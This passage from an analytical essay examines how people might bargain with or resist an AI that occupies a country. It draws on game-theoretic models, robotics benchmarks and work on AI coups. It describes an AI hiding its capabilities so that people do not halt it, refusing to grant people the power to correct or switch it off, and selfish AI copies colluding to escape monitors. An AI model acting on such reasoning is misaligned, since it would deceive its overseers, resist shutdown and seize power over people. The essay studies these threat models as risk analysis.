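Mohseni uses a game-theoretic model to work out when people would stay at least as well off as they were before AI, even if the AI cared nothing about them. Their leverage is the output the AI would lose without their cooperation, plus the output they could destroy if bargaining failed. The largest share of resources the AI would concede to avoid a breakdown equals this total divided by what the AI could produce, and automation reduces that share.

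| Stage | Output the AI would lose without people | Output people could destroy | Most the AI would concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI needs many workers | 40% | 5% | 45% |
| Robots do most of the work | 10% | 2% | 12% |
| Robots do all of the work | 0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

An occupied population might settle for much less than it had before AI, so even a 12% concession could be worth having. In the last row, people have almost nothing to bargain with.

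Mohseni assumes, without trying to prove it, that AI will become less dependent on people as it grows more capable. A robotics test from late 2026 gives some idea of how far this has gone. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), general-purpose language models controlled a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Every model could reliably walk the robot to a goal. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no attempt at the laundry ended with an item in the washing machine. Repairing a power line or another robot probably requires the hand skills these models lacked.

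Robots already do better at some narrow jobs. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's most capable model for controlling robots. A humanoid running it picked and packed car parts for Mercedes-Benz with 96% success, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026). The robot took metal brackets from bins on working production lines in Hungary and Germany. But the company did not disclose how many trials it ran or how fast the lines were moving, as the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) noted in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026).

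Robots have improved very fast. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five benchmarks of robot control. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, and then to 43% in the next three months. Robots are still slow, and they can't yet do most of the tasks in tests on real machines.

Predictions about robots have often been wrong. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) collects decades of predictions that household robots were about to arrive, including a South Korean minister's promise of one in every home by 2020. More recently, people have expected too little. After robots beat a difficult test for humanoids within months, its designer told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what simple machines could do (*He built the ultimate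 test for humanoid robots*). At the end of 2026 an AI occupier would still need a great many human workers, but that may not be true in ten years.

Even an AI that needs human labour may not need any particular group of workers. Mohseni proves that if the AI can get the same input from several identical groups, they undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. The Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines used to print the most advanced chips, is much harder to replace than a province's warehouse workers. But whoever controls ASML would have the bargaining power, and they might use it only for themselves.

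Losing this leverage could also be dangerous, because an occupier that needs workers has to keep them alive and fairly healthy. After tractors and motor vehicles replaced horses and mules in the United States, most of the animals disappeared.

### Guards, informers and collaborators

Occupiers have usually ruled partly through local people. An AI might also pay or threaten people to work as guards, clerks and informers. These workers would fear death and could change sides or refuse orders, so insurgents could still put pressure on the AI through them. Portugal's wars in Africa ended because its own officers turned against the fighting.

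Collaborators also care about who will win. An AI that never tired of the occupation would give its human guards less reason to fear the kind of withdrawal that demoralised Afghan soldiers. But the guards might expect it to replace them as soon as it had enough robots. Scholars of war call this a commitment problem, because a party whose power is growing cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms once it is stronger. A guard who expects to lose the job to a machine in five years has less reason to make enemies among the neighbours now.

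Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that automation could remove this check on power. People who seize a country have always needed others to fight and govern for them, and AI systems could eventually do both jobs. Davidson and colleagues mainly worry about small groups of people using AI to take power, but the argument also applies to an AI acting for itself. One commenter on their work thinks a misaligned AI could take power during such a coup, because whoever attempted it would have to trust the AI and could not easily use people to control it at the same time.

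If ten technicians maintain the machines that replaced 10,000 guards, those ten could do the occupier a lot of harm by refusing to work. But the occupier can watch ten people, and pay them enough to stay loyal, far more easily than 10,000. Human refusal may therefore become a weaker check well before machines can do all the work.

### Rival states, rival systems and copies that disagree

Unless an AI ruled the whole world, it would still have to deal with foreign governments. They could help the insurgents, as they have in many human wars. They could also use economic pressure, as the United States did to get the Dutch out of Indonesia, and refuse to sell the AI any chips or robots. Governments already restrict this trade for other reasons. Many robot bodies come from China, and the United States has moved to ban future sales of those on security grounds, according to The Next Web's *Google’s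 new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*.

Rival AI systems might also restrain an occupier, though not necessarily for people's benefit. If several systems competed for human workers, they would bid up their offers. But in Mohseni's model, no system would offer more than human cooperation was worth to it, and that value falls to zero as AI becomes independent of people.

Threats between AI systems could also hurt bystanders. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) gives the example of a business owner who threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements unless a competitor leaves the market. If the competitor refuses and the owner carries out the threat, both are worse off. In an occupied country, a rival might similarly threaten to destroy a power station on which millions of people depend. The paper explores giving an AI an extra goal that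 diverts such threats towards something its owner doesn't care about. An AI occupier might adopt such a goal to protect itself, but it would have no obvious reason to protect the population.

An occupier might also consist of many copies of an AI, some of which could want to leave or to treat people better. Mohseni's analysis suggests that these copies would often lose influence. A copy that gives resources to people has fewer left to expand with, so selfish copies spread unless something penalises them. Suppose generous copies give 10% of their resources to people, while monitors catch half of the selfish copies and take 30% of what those have. Selfish copies then lose 15% on average, more than the generous copies give away, so the selfish copies die out.

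The outcome can change if the monitors are copies too and selfish copies don't report each other. Once a third of the copies are selfish, monitors catch only a third of the selfish copies, and the average penalty falls to 10%. Beyond that point the selfish copies take over. Copies of a single system might also agree about nearly everything, and then no faction would favor withdrawal.

### What there would be to bargain over

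*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein 2025) applies the standard bargaining model of war to people and AI. War destroys resources, so there is usually some division of them that both sides would prefer to fighting. In the invented cases below, the two sides dispute resources worth 100, and a war would cost people 15.

| Situation | What the AI expects from war | What people expect from war | AI's share in a deal that suits both |
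|---|---|---|---|
| The AI has an 80% chance of winning, and war costs it 10 | 70 | 5 | 70 to 95 |
| The same, but war costs the AI only 1 | 79 | 5 | 79 to 95 |
| As in the first row, but people think they have a 60% chance | 70 | 45 | None |
| The AI has a 99% chance of winning, and war costs it 1 | 98 | −14 | 98 to 100 |

In the third case the two sides fight because they disagree about who would win. Goldstein thinks this is especially likely between people and AI, because AI abilities are hard to measure and nobody can easily tell how a system reasons. The fighting may not settle the disagreement quickly, because the loss of machines reveals little about a side's resolve, as Gartzke argued about drones.

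In the last case, some deals are better for both sides than war, but none gives people more than 2 out of 100, so an agreement may do them very little good.

Human enemies sometimes limit a war by sparing each other's cities or treating prisoners well. Goldstein points out that an AI may have no cities, civilians or territory of its own, so such exchanges would be harder to arrange. It is also unclear who could make a deal for the AI side. If many systems took part in the occupation without a common government, an agreement with one would not bind the rest.

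Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein have proposed giving AI systems the right to own property and make contracts. They start from a prisoner's dilemma in which humans and AIs each do best by attacking, whatever the other side does, although both would prefer peace. Regular trade could change this by giving each side something to lose. The proposal is more useful for preventing a war than for ending an occupation, because an occupier controls the courts that would enforce the contracts. It also works only while people have something to sell that the AI needs.

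### Whether resistance would be over quickly

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that people would lose a conflict with a superintelligence, an AI far better than humans at almost every mental task. They expect it to hide its intentions until it could win, and then to use methods nobody had foreseen. If they are right, a long guerrilla war is very unlikely. A commenter on *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, Goldstein's online introduction to his paper, similarly objects that people cannot negotiate with a hurricane or an asteroid.

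The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they are writing about different kinds of AI. Goldstein limits his analysis to AI with roughly human-level power and says that bargaining models don't apply to people who step on ant-hills. Salib and Goldstein likewise set aside systems that, in a passage Mohseni quotes, "may simply not need anything from humans". Yudkowsky and Soares are writing about those systems. An AI has good reasons to bargain if it needs people and would run a serious risk by trying to destroy them, but it has no need to if neither is true.

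Much therefore depends on how quickly AI passes from one condition to the other, and on whether it would fight before then. An AI that expected to become much stronger could wait. Mohseni shows that a highly capable AI has a reason to hide its abilities if people would halt it once they recognised how capable it was, provided that hiding them is easy enough and such systems are not too common. People might then see no sign of a conflict until it was too late to resist.

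But an AI can't always choose when to act. It might have to fight early because people were about to shut it down or a rival was overtaking it. Even an AI that was brilliant at planning could depend on human factories for years, since mines and chip plants take a long time to build. A long occupation is most plausible when an AI can rule people but still needs their labor.

Whether an AI occupier would stop or bargain also depends on its goals. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to have aims it could always advance with more matter and energy, which would give it a reason to take whatever people have. An AI with limited aims might leave people alone once it had enough. Even then, it might need few of its resources to provide food and housing, but it would find it hard to grant people the power to correct it or switch it off, because that could threaten everything it wanted.

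If an AI became vastly more capable than people before it acted, Yudkowsky and Soares are probably right that resistance would be brief, and we could learn little about it from past insurgencies. A long struggle is much more plausible if the AI acts while its machines still need people to keep running. Nobody knows which case is more likely.

### Why patience makes a bargain harder

An AI that never tires can wait for better terms. In the economist Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 bargaining model, two sides take turns making offers, and a settlement is worth less to both the longer it takes. The more patient side gets more. If each year of delay reduces the settlement's value by 20% for people but by only 1% for the AI, and offers follow each other quickly, the AI gets about 20/21 of the gain from making peace.

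In the first bargaining case, that gain was 25. Two equally patient sides would split it evenly, leaving people with 17.5 out of 100. Against the patient AI, people get about 6, barely more than the 5 they expect from war. Similarly, in Mohseni's model, as the AI's bargaining power approaches its maximum, people get only the greater of what they would have if talks failed and what the AI must give them to keep them working.

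But an AI that doesn't tire can still have reason to settle quickly. Suppose peace would free resources that let it expand by 10% a year. Waiting would then lose it about 11% a year instead of 1%, its share of the gain would fall to about 65%, and people would end up with about 14 out of 100. An ambitious AI may therefore be less patient than one that only wants to keep what it has. A rival could also make it less patient, because delay would let the rival get ahead.

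A deal also has to last. When France left Algeria, French voters did not want to go back, so the Algerians could be fairly sure that the war was over. War-weariness makes a human power's withdrawal believable. An AI that left because the occupation had become harder to sustain could return as soon as it became easier. People would know that and have good reason to keep their weapons, which the AI might see as a reason not to leave.

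The insurgents would also have to keep their side of the deal. An AI gains nothing from concessions if attacks continue, so heavy losses would lead it to make a deal only if the insurgents' negotiators could stop most of the attacks. A divided resistance might inflict heavy losses and still have nobody who could do that.

The AI would also have to lose something by breaking its word. A rival power could impose that loss, and so could workers who supplied something the AI could not get elsewhere, but the AI might escape both constraints as it grew. Mohseni therefore argues for binding an AI to future terms while people can still halt its development. Once it occupied a country, people would have lost much of their leverage to get such terms.
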